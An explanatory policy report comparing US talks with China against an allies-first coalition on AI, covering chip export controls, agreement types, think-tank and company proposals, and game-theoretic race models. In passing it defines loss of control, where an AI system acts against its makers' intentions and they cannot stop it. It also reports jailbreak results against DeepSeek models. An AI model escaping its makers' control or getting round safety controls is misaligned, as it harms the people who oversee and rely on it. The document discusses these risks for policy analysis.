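# US AI diplomacy: negotiating with China or building a coalition of allies

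## The two routes and the facts behind the choice

Artificial intelligence (AI) diplomacy is governments' efforts to agree on how to build, sell, use and control AI. The United States has two main routes. The bilateral route centres on direct talks with the Chinese government, because China is the other country that builds the most advanced systems. The allied route centres on a US-led group of allies and partners that coordinates without China. Successive administrations have used both, and the dispute is over which should have priority.

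The United States pursued both routes within five days in November 2026. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partner governments, committing to protect the AI supply chain together (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). The next day the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. On 19 November President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

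### What it means to put one route first

The US can talk to Japan and China in the same week. Prioritising one route here means deciding whose agreement US officials seek first, what they offer for it, and which goal they favour when the two conflict.

The order matters because the first agreement limits the second. If the United States settles terms with its allies first, China gets a finished position to accept or refuse, whereas settling with China first leaves the allies out of the bargain. Some proposals take advantage of this by planning the order in advance, which is called sequencing. For example, the United States could build a coalition first and then bargain with China from that position.

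Partner governments want reliable access to American chips and AI models, and a place in the industry that supplies them, while China wants relief from US limits on chip sales. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, an article from shortly before the May 2026 Trump-Xi summit in Beijing, cites people familiar with the 2024 US-China talks in Geneva who said the Chinese side refused to discuss AI safety unless Washington first lifted those limits. The two routes conflict most directly over chips, because the United States cannot easily ask its partners to keep advanced chips from China while offering China those chips in exchange for a safety agreement.

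Demanding loyalty from allies also conflicts with negotiating with China. *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the State Department prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI that they must choose between the US-led coalition and Beijing's rival framework. Asking partners to turn down Chinese proposals will make it harder for Washington to bring them a joint US-Chinese one. Chinese officials object to the coalition itself. *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (Zhang, 2026), a commentary in China's Science and Technology Daily, relays the Foreign Ministry's complaint about closed and exclusive "small circles".

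Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". The timing offers some support for this, since new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting did not prevent an understanding there. But it was an easy test, because a promise to keep a human in the decision does not require either country to give up any chips. An agreement that touched on who may buy or use computing power would be much harder to keep separate from competition.

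### Models, compute and chips

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models have only recently gained dangerous skills. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company declined to release it to the public. Several officials in the Trump administration, which had until then opposed restrictions on AI developers, began to talk about regulation.

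A model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters that a developer sets by training it on data. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which they can monitor and cut off. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Leading Chinese developers publish most of their models. Werbach (2025) observed in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the leading American laboratories release weaker models openly and keep their strongest closed. An agreement between the United States and its allies that covered only closed models would therefore leave out many capable models.

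Training and running these models takes computing power ("compute"), most of it from specialised chips in large data centres. Governments can control compute more easily than ideas or data, which cross borders unseen, because chips are physical goods from a handful of firms. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* estimates that the two countries together house about 90% of the world's frontier computing power, and infers that only they have real regulatory clout. That is a good argument for the bilateral route, but it is incomplete because the figure doesn't show where the chips come from.

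The most advanced chips come from a chain that runs almost entirely through US allies and partners:

- American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI processors. American firms also make some of the machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip.
- The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns.
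- Japanese firms make other essential machines, such as those that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, and many of the chemicals themselves.
- The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the processors that Nvidia and others design.
- The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

A gap at any of these points weakens the whole barrier, so the United States cannot reliably maintain it alone. This is probably the strongest factual argument for putting allies first. However, the membership of US-led groupings does not quite match the list of countries that control these points. The main grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate partner countries on AI supply chains. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, counts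 the Netherlands among the countries that formed the group but lists Taiwan only as a guest. Neither was among the first ten signatories in San Francisco, although Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reported that the Netherlands would probably sign within days.

Export controls are the legal tool for closing the chain. A government lists certain goods, such as AI chips or chipmaking machines, and forbids firms to sell them to named countries or buyers without a licence. US rules also cover many goods that foreign firms make with American technology, so Washington can block some foreign sales without the foreign government's consent, though doing so strains relations. In November 2026 the best chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's top products. A ban on shipments does not stop a Chinese company from renting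 the same chips in a data centre in a third country, but the Commerce Department's November measures also covered such remote access.

Bessent told CNBC, in the interview that AsiaOne carried, that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 while they tried to build up a domestic chip industry. If that continues, permission to buy the chip will be a weak inducement in negotiations with China.

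### What coordination might be for

Much of the disagreement over which route to take is about goals. People who want a crisis hotline and people who want to slow the AI race can both call for "talks with China", but they need quite different things from the Chinese government.

One purpose is to keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs. In an interview on the sidelines of the May 2026 Beijing summit, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to do this. He is quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a written discussion among specialists. One contributor proposed starting with biological weapons and suggested that both governments could have firms that make synthetic DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences, or could require safeguards in AI models. Interests overlap here more than almost anywhere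 else, since neither state gains if a terrorist group can build a pathogen. The allied route can help, for instance by protecting closed models from theft, but it can do little about open-weight models from Chinese developers. For those, Beijing's cooperation looks hard to replace. Werbach also raises a technical question the two countries could study together, which is whether digital fingerprints could show which open model an attacker had used.

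Rules for avoiding military crises almost always have to be agreed between rivals. Allies whose forces operate beside American ones have a stake in these rules, but they cannot make promises on behalf of the Chinese armed forces. In late 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding applies the same principle to major military operations in general. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Werbach notes that many dangerous uses of frontier AI have military or intelligence value, including finding unknown software flaws to attack, recruiting agents through persuasion, and disrupting an enemy's own AI. He expects neither country to give these up, which makes rules on who takes the final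 decision more attainable than rules on what AI can do.

Another purpose is to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Such an accident in either country could harm both, and an agreement without China would leave out one of the two places where it is most likely to begin. The obstacle is that sharing safety knowledge could reveal technical secrets. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University remarks in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* that it is hard to tell data for monitoring safety from information that helps in building AI. The two sides could agree on common tests for dangerous behaviour and keep their results to themselves. Each country would then understand its own systems better but gain no assurance about the other's.

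Slowing a race requires far more, because developers and governments may cut back on caution for fear that a rival will get ahead, and a general slowdown relieves that fear only if everyone near the front takes part. The allied route can slow China by withholding chips, but it doesn't slow the United States. Slowing is also the purpose with the least support in Washington. Werbach describes the Biden administration as treating AI as a race that the country could lead without necessarily winning, while the Trump administration gave its AI Action Plan the subtitle "Winning the Race". In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Chinese diplomats have suggested a pause in AI development, but some American observers doubt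 that they mean it.

Another contributor to the ChinaFile discussion doubts that there is a single AI race. American and Chinese organisations have different strengths in areas such as drug discovery, facial recognition and chatbots, and a small lead on some measure may make no practical difference. On this view, states are really racing in military applications. If so, a useful slowdown could be narrower than its advocates suppose, but it would apply to the uses governments are least willing to limit.

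Technical standards, such as agreed methods for testing a model before release, suit the allied route better. Britain and Singapore have made the evaluation of AI systems central to their national policies, and the United States has also done work in this area. A testing standard becomes more useful with each country that adopts it, and it still works if one large country stays out. China has something to contribute, since its regulators already assess chatbots before licensing them, and Werbach thinks that assessments will eventually have to work across borders. These are reasons to bring China in at some point, but the allies don't need to wait for it.

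The allied route in its present form has another, mainly commercial and strategic purpose. In remarks at the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, set out three aims, none of them about safety: to produce the best technology, to make American-led systems the global default, and to secure the supply chains behind them. Werbach noticed the shift in 2025, when he wrote that "American AI" had come to mean AI on US-controlled chips and models, rather than AI from countries that accept substantive commitments. The San Francisco signatories plan a working group on AI security and resilience, which might eventually take up safety rules. For now, anyone who favours the allied route on safety grounds has to show that a coalition for supply and sales would also accept safety obligations.

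### How binding an agreement can be

The table below lists five types of agreement between governments in order of how binding they are, with examples from AI where possible and otherwise from arms control.

| Commitment | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Officials explain their plans, worries and methods. Nobody promises to change anything. | The US-China dialogue on AI announced in September 2026 |
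| Joint statement | Leaders endorse a principle, usually without legal force. | The Biden-Xi statement of 2024 on nuclear weapons |
| Incident channel | Each side agrees on a line of communication for warnings and questions when something goes wrong. | The US-China channel for AI incidents, also agreed in September 2026 |
| Executive agreement | The president commits the United States under international law without a treaty vote in the Senate. A later president can usually withdraw. | The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 |
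| Ratified treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify. | The New START treaty of 2010 on US and Russian nuclear arms |

On AI, the United States and China have so far stayed on the lower three rungs. The American and Chinese announcements of September 2026, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit the two governments to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up the incident channel. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text keeps the ordinary term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

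Joint statements can commit the parties to very little. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and made no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

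The allied groupings are not much more binding. Zhang, a critic of Pax Silica, cites the Elcano institute's judgement that its founding declaration was a non-binding statement of intent, to be read as a political signal and not as new policy. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, thinks much better of the grouping but records the same criticism. The allied route can, however, rely on national law. If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan each restrict the same machines, the restrictions bind their companies whether or not the three governments have signed an agreement. The US and Chinese governments could in principle act in parallel too, each writing its own safety rules in the light of the same research, but neither would then have a promise from the other to rely on.

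Legal form is also a poor guide to how much an agreement demands, since a treaty can be vague and an executive agreement can provide for inspectors. The most ambitious arrangement in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* is a formal agreement to develop common safety tests and share the results. It would probably require inspections, or reports on data-centre activity to an international body like the one that already monitors nuclear material. Less ambitious arrangements need none of this, so they are quick to reach but also easy to abandon. American diplomats recall that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. A dialogue on AI could also end over an unrelated dispute.

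## The case for talks with China, the case for allies first, and proposals to combine them

Few people in this debate want only talks or only a coalition. Many advocates of talks would keep the limits on chip sales to China, and the leading advocates of an allied coalition support some engagement with China. But advocates of talks think the two countries can already reduce some dangers by talking, while advocates of a coalition think Beijing will not take safety talks seriously until it has fallen further behind in AI.

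### Talks with China

The argument for talks assumes that a model built in either country can help someone cause a disaster in the other, and that neither government can prevent this alone. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) cites US government research on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under a standard jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safety controls, the DeepSeek models gave harmful responses 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, so better safeguards at American companies do little to reduce the risk.

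*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes the most modest proposal, which is for specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare methods of testing models and reducing risks. The agenda would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and model errors that could damage critical infrastructure. It would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop publishing model weights. Neither side would adopt a safeguard in exchange for a promise from the other, so the talks would not be a negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons as an example. Each government already wanted to keep humans in control of these weapons for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only the announcement. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes the talks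 could define "red lines" for cyber operations, model theft and other dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious until the two sides have built some trust.

Knight and Singer propose that officials could safely share how they look for dangers, but should withhold what they find. Officials could discuss how to organise red teams, which attack a model to expose its weaknesses, but not the specific tactics that worked. They could discuss how to run a safe laboratory study of whether a model helps people make dangerous compounds, but not how experts get the model to give that help. They could also discuss filters and other tools outside the model, but nothing that requires access to its inner workings. This rule may be hard to follow, since RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that safety technology often has other uses. RAND still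 sees value in starting early, because past contact made it easier for Washington and Moscow to cooperate on nuclear safety.

Advocates also have to explain why new talks would go better than the 2024 meeting in Geneva, to which Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argues that China now takes extreme risks more seriously. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has tested 18 models across seven areas of risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. The tests are good evidence that Chinese researchers take these risks seriously, but weaker evidence that the officials who would have to act on the findings do.

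On officials, Knight and Singer offer a precedent from biology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer claim only that China's rules match Western ones "at least on paper". Gene editing was also an easier case than AI, because China gave up no military or economic power by banning the practice.

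In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects each country to act on safety only when it sees an advantage for itself, whatever the other does. Sheehan calls this "AI safety in parallel". Talks would help each side build safer systems and show it how seriously the other takes the problem. Without them, each side's leaders will assume the other is ignoring safety in order to win. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety from each exchange against the gain in capability. For example, a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary.

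Sheehan and Singer both reject trading chips for safety. Sheehan argues that AI safety needs sustained effort, which a government will not sustain if it sees safety as a concession. If Chinese officials only want to bargain over chips, he would walk away from the talks.

These proposals are hard to fault as a first step because they don't require the United States to trust China or give up its chip controls. But a Chinese company could still release a dangerous model, and Sheehan accepts that his approach may be insufficient. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the talks planned for September 2026 to go somewhat further. It didn't expect a treaty, but it urged officials to discuss loss of control over AI and begin talking about ways to moderate the speed of AI development.

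The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, proposes an international halt to advances in AI capabilities, probably led by the United States and China, until researchers know how to safely build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. MIRI expects that superintelligence built before then could destroy both countries, so winning the race would protect neither.

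MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) cites precedents in which rivals joined forces against a worse enemy. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. MIRI finds it plausible that one government would be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other would have enough doubt to hesitate. Together they would have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence, because the possible rewards would tempt some developers so strongly that threats wouldn't deter them.

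MIRI acknowledges the objection that this threat is not clear, external or defeatable in the way an army is, and replies that it will become clearer with time. That may happen, but the plan depends on it. The wartime allies could see who was invading them, whereas Trump's warning in Shenzhen was about regulation. A halt also requires far more reliable compliance than an exchange of testing methods, because a government that secretly continued could gain an enormous advantage.

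### Allies first

On 17 June 2026, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Amodei listed several areas for cooperation:

- structured access to frontier models, which means access on agreed terms instead of general release
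- trade in chips and critical components that excludes China
- joint work on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence.

Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a looser international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. His wording allowed for China's participation, though all three executives wanted democracies to stay ahead. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

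Amodei had published a fuller plan a few days earlier, in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Coalition members would coordinate their regulation, share AI's economic benefits and defend one another against AI-enabled attacks. They would also have to reject using AI for repression. The group would start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei hopes the benefits of membership, and the disadvantages of staying outside, would eventually bring in the whole world.

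China seems unlikely to join on these terms, because members would have to renounce using AI for censorship and repression, which Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of already doing. Unless China's political system changed, Beijing could negotiate with the coalition only as a non-member.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives the strategic reasoning for staying ahead. Its argument has four main steps:

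- Computing power is the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and the United States and its allies control the best chips.
- Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The last of these is called distillation.
- If Washington and its allies close these routes, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028.
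- A lead of that size would let democracies set the rules, reduce the pressure on developers to skip safety tests, and give the United States leverage over Beijing.

Anthropic therefore supports safety talks with China but thinks they will go best when the United States has a large advantage. In the paper's other scenario, the two countries are nearly even in AI in 2028. Companies on both sides rush to release products, governments hesitate to regulate, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

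The paper cites the same DeepSeek test as Knight and Singer. They treat it as a reason to work with China on safeguards, while Anthropic treats it as a reason to keep China behind. But Chinese open-weight models would keep improving while the United States built its lead. A longer lead would give defenders more time before each new capability reached an open-weight model, though it would not prevent this.

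Jeffrey Ding criticizes the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He challenges seven assumptions, beginning with the timetable. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now expects transformative AI by 2028. Ding also doubts that new capabilities will spread through armies and economies within weeks. His research found that earlier general-purpose technologies, including electricity, took decades to spread. If AI follows the same pattern, the next two years matter less and the long-term drawbacks of chip controls matter more. One drawback is that the controls push China to build a chip industry that later controls can't restrict.

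Ding also does not accept that China would pull ahead in using AI if its models matched American ones. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies. He objects to a choice between only two futures, and to the idea of separate American and Chinese AI systems, since the American company Perplexity has offered its customers Chinese models.

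Two of Ding's points bear on whether the US should turn first to China or to its allies. He is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and cites a formal model in which adding competitors sometimes reduces the danger. He also argues that tighter chip controls will undermine the safety cooperation that Anthropic says it wants, especially if features built into chips become a way to check compliance. He allows that the controls might still be justified despite this harm, but says their supporters should acknowledge it.

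A reader commented under the article that Ding dismisses recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Ding does discuss the idea, but his evidence is thin. It comes from a team of three OpenAI engineers who built software without writing code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. Models have improved since then. Anthropic's paper also gives an example of rapid adoption. With access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But finding bugs is much easier to speed up than reorganising an army, so Ding may be wrong about cyberattacks and right about most other military uses.

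Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, makes a different objection. He or she argues that such a group will struggle to verify what happens where the risks are and to win acceptance from countries that had no part in writing its rules. Ryan points out that the main nuclear non-proliferation institutions included rivals as well as friends, and wants the United Nations to begin work on verification. The UN would probably be slower to agree than a small coalition, but Amodei's plan relies on outsiders eventually accepting standards they did not help to write.

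A coalition built on access to American AI has to convince its members that the access will last, and allies have reason to be cautious. Five days before the G7 lunch, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone in response. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) expects the episode to make it hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models, since American ones might be cut off overnight.

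### Pressure and dialogue together

The most developed proposal for combining the routes comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published shortly before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, he argued that no worthwhile safety agreement was yet possible. In his view, the Chinese government cares more about catching up in AI than about terrorists using it, and treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. It also distrusts arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists describe as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. He thinks that even if China signed an agreement now, nobody could verify compliance and China would be unlikely to keep it.

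McGuire sees three ways to change this. The first is for Washington to loosen its export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its word. He rejects this because China could break its word and use its stronger AI against the United States. The second is to keep the present policy and wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing nine months after that crisis. He rejects waiting because it relies on a disaster terrible enough to change minds in Beijing.

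McGuire favors "maximum pressure" alongside a narrow dialogue. The United States would close the remaining gaps in its export controls and try to extend its lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. Meanwhile, US and Chinese officials would discuss only safety, not export controls. McGuire expects that if China were falling rapidly behind, its government would come to want even modest limits on American AI. He also thinks it would be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American systems could catch it cheating.

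This plan offers a reason China might change its mind, which the proposals for technical exchange mostly do not. But McGuire's main historical example, the missile crisis, does not support the plan very well. The crisis frightened both superpowers into negotiating, which is more like waiting for a shock than applying economic pressure. The plan also depends on the United States accepting limits on its own AI when its advantage is greatest. McGuire calls these limits modest, but a president who had spent years widening the lead might see no reason to give any of it up.

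Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, warn that Chinese leaders who saw American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule might cut corners on safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan. Brundage and Werner want the United States to keep competing while assuring Beijing that it does not intend to destabilise the Chinese government. The two countries would negotiate commitments that each could verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power.

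They also disagree with McGuire about timing. They argue that export controls have slowed China but only postpone the day when it has very powerful AI, so they would negotiate soon, before Beijing fully mobilises its industry. McGuire and Anthropic expect a bigger lead to bring better terms later. The choice depends largely on whether American leverage is growing or shrinking, which the older debate over technology exports has never settled. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes one side of that debate as assuming that American technology will always be better, so withholding it does the US little harm. The other side thinks overly strict controls encourage foreign competitors, which may end up ahead.

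MacCarthy and Schonander would let any G7 coalition proceed separately from the talks with China, instead of putting one before the other. They agree with McGuire that export controls do not belong in the safety talks. But unlike him, they do not want the talks to lead towards limits on Chinese capabilities, because Chinese officials who suspected that purpose would have little reason to speak openly about safety.

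### Commercial and institutional interests

Anthropic has a financial stake in much of what it recommends, because it sells access to closed models and competes with cheaper open-weight ones from China. Yao Xu and Guo Borui, in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), argue that Amodei's programme suits the company. Mandatory testing would cost Anthropic little, because it already does much of the work, but would burden start-ups and open-source developers. By warning about danger, the company advertises its safety expertise to investors. Its support for chip controls and a democratic coalition might repair its strained relations with the Trump administration.

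The company also spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects that included export controls and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It published "2028" on 14 May, the day Trump met Xi in Beijing, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* called the timing no coincidence. Tarun Chhabra, who headed the American team in Geneva, was Anthropic's head of national security when he testified to the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). Ding suspects that "2028" met little public criticism partly because many people qualified to criticise it work for Anthropic or would like to.

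Amodei has answered some of these charges. He wrote in July, when Anthropic declined to sign an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, that the company had never sought to ban them and that less capable ones were "a public good". Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) also reported that the company backed a petition for tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development, which could slow its own business. Yao and Guo themselves observe that the June restrictions badly hurt the company, so siding with Washington has not reliably benefited it.

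Other participants have interests too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the open letter, and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Arthur Mensch warned in POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) that American firms could entrench themselves abroad by owning the standards. He heads Mistral, a French developer that competes with those firms. MacCarthy suspects that some support for excluding Chinese models is plain protectionism, like the American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, though he also lists American companies that save money by using Chinese models. Defence contractors have also gained from talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* mentions a $249 million Defense Department deal for the AI company Scale in 2022.

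Chinese critics are no more neutral. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, complained that Anthropic had advised tougher measures instead of dialogue, and Beijing has an obvious interest in looser chip controls. These interests are a reason to prefer independent measurements to a company's or a government's own account of who is ahead and why, though they don't show that either side's arguments are wrong.

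### The premises that evidence can test

The choice between the routes depends on six disputed premises.

- Nobody can contain the risk without China. All the advocates of talks rely on this, and McGuire accepts it for the long term. MacCarthy's idea that American cloud companies and download sites should refuse uncertified foreign models would reduce the danger without Beijing's consent, but attackers could still get the models elsewhere.
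- A lead gives leverage. Anthropic and McGuire need the United States to be able to widen its lead and hold it long enough to bargain. They also need Beijing to respond by negotiating and not simply by building more chips.
- Beijing would bargain and then comply. MIRI's halt fails without this, and so does the last stage of McGuire's plan. Sheehan's parallel measures can do some good even if it is false.
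- Allies will follow and have something to contribute. Their place in the chip supply chain matters to any plan for slowing China. It is less clear that they would enforce American policy at a cost to their own companies, or rely on models that Washington can switch off.
- Each side can check the other's compliance. McGuire thinks this is impossible at present, while Brundage and Werner think that tracking computing power could make it possible. Technical exchange needs much less checking than a limit on development does.
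- Pursuing one route need not spoil the other. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all expect safety talks to survive alongside chip controls, if officials keep the subjects apart. Ding expects tighter controls to damage cooperation, and the Geneva talks offer some support for that.

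## What formal models and crisis exercises suggest

Economists and political scientists study races and agreements with simplified games, in which each player has a few choices and picks the one that is best for itself given what the others do. These games can show what would have to be true for talks with China, or a coalition of allies, to make anyone safer, but they cannot predict what Beijing will do.

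### Races in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if a rival's AI works. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

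Each team is tempted to give up a little safety for a better chance of winning, and its rivals respond by doing the same, until no team can gain by changing its safety level alone (a Nash equilibrium). When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level at equilibrium equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Both routes could improve that ratio. Chip controls that slowed China might increase the American lead, and talks that built trust might reduce enmity. But if the controls also made China more hostile, the two effects could cancel out. A lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 0.6 gives a safety level of 0.5, and so does a lead of 0.45 with an enmity of 0.9. Anthropic and McGuire want a longer lead partly for safety, but in this model the controls would improve safety only if they increased the lead by a larger percentage than they increased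 enmity.

The table gives the chance of a disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, for teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

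Nobody can measure enmity or capability on these scales, so the percentages mean little, but comparing them is useful. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams usually increase it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging teams, which a coalition could do among its own companies. When everyone knows all capabilities, merging five hostile teams into two cuts the risk from 83% to 67%. Halving the enmity between the remaining two cuts the risk further, to 42%, but if one of them is Chinese, the allies cannot reduce that enmity alone.

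The teams are safest when nobody knows who is ahead, which weakens the case for the United States and China sharing more information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the effect of openness depends on how much luck the race involves. In their model, two states compete, and the one with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win. They call the strength of this advantage "decisiveness". A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and 73% of the time at a decisiveness of 10.

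High decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Openness can then do harm, because two states that learn they are nearly level may both neglect safety, though they may compete less if they learn they are far apart. In the main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

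Emery-Xu and colleagues give Cold War examples of both effects. In the 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without proving they had them. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Sputnik satellite, by contrast, publicly demonstrated what Soviet engineers could do and started a race between two closely matched rivals.

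If AI follows this pattern, the two governments would be safer revealing their capabilities early, while progress is still uncertain, than in a close race near the finish. Exchanging only testing methods, as Knight and Singer propose, avoids much of the risk because it doesn't show who is ahead.

Another result favours including China in any agreement. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness cause one too, the risk rises, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and so invests less in it. This version fits open-weight AI well, since a company does not have to be ahead to release something dangerous.

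How a country behaves when it is losing also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which a wider gap between rivals makes a race safer if they are only mildly hostile, but more dangerous if they are bitter enemies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and brought a larger immediate reward, but it increased the risk of a loss for the player who chose it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour both pushed players towards unsafe choices. This is weak evidence about Beijing, because the players were not governments and each risked only a private loss. But it is a reason to doubt that China would become more careful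 under "maximum pressure".

### When rivals might slow down together

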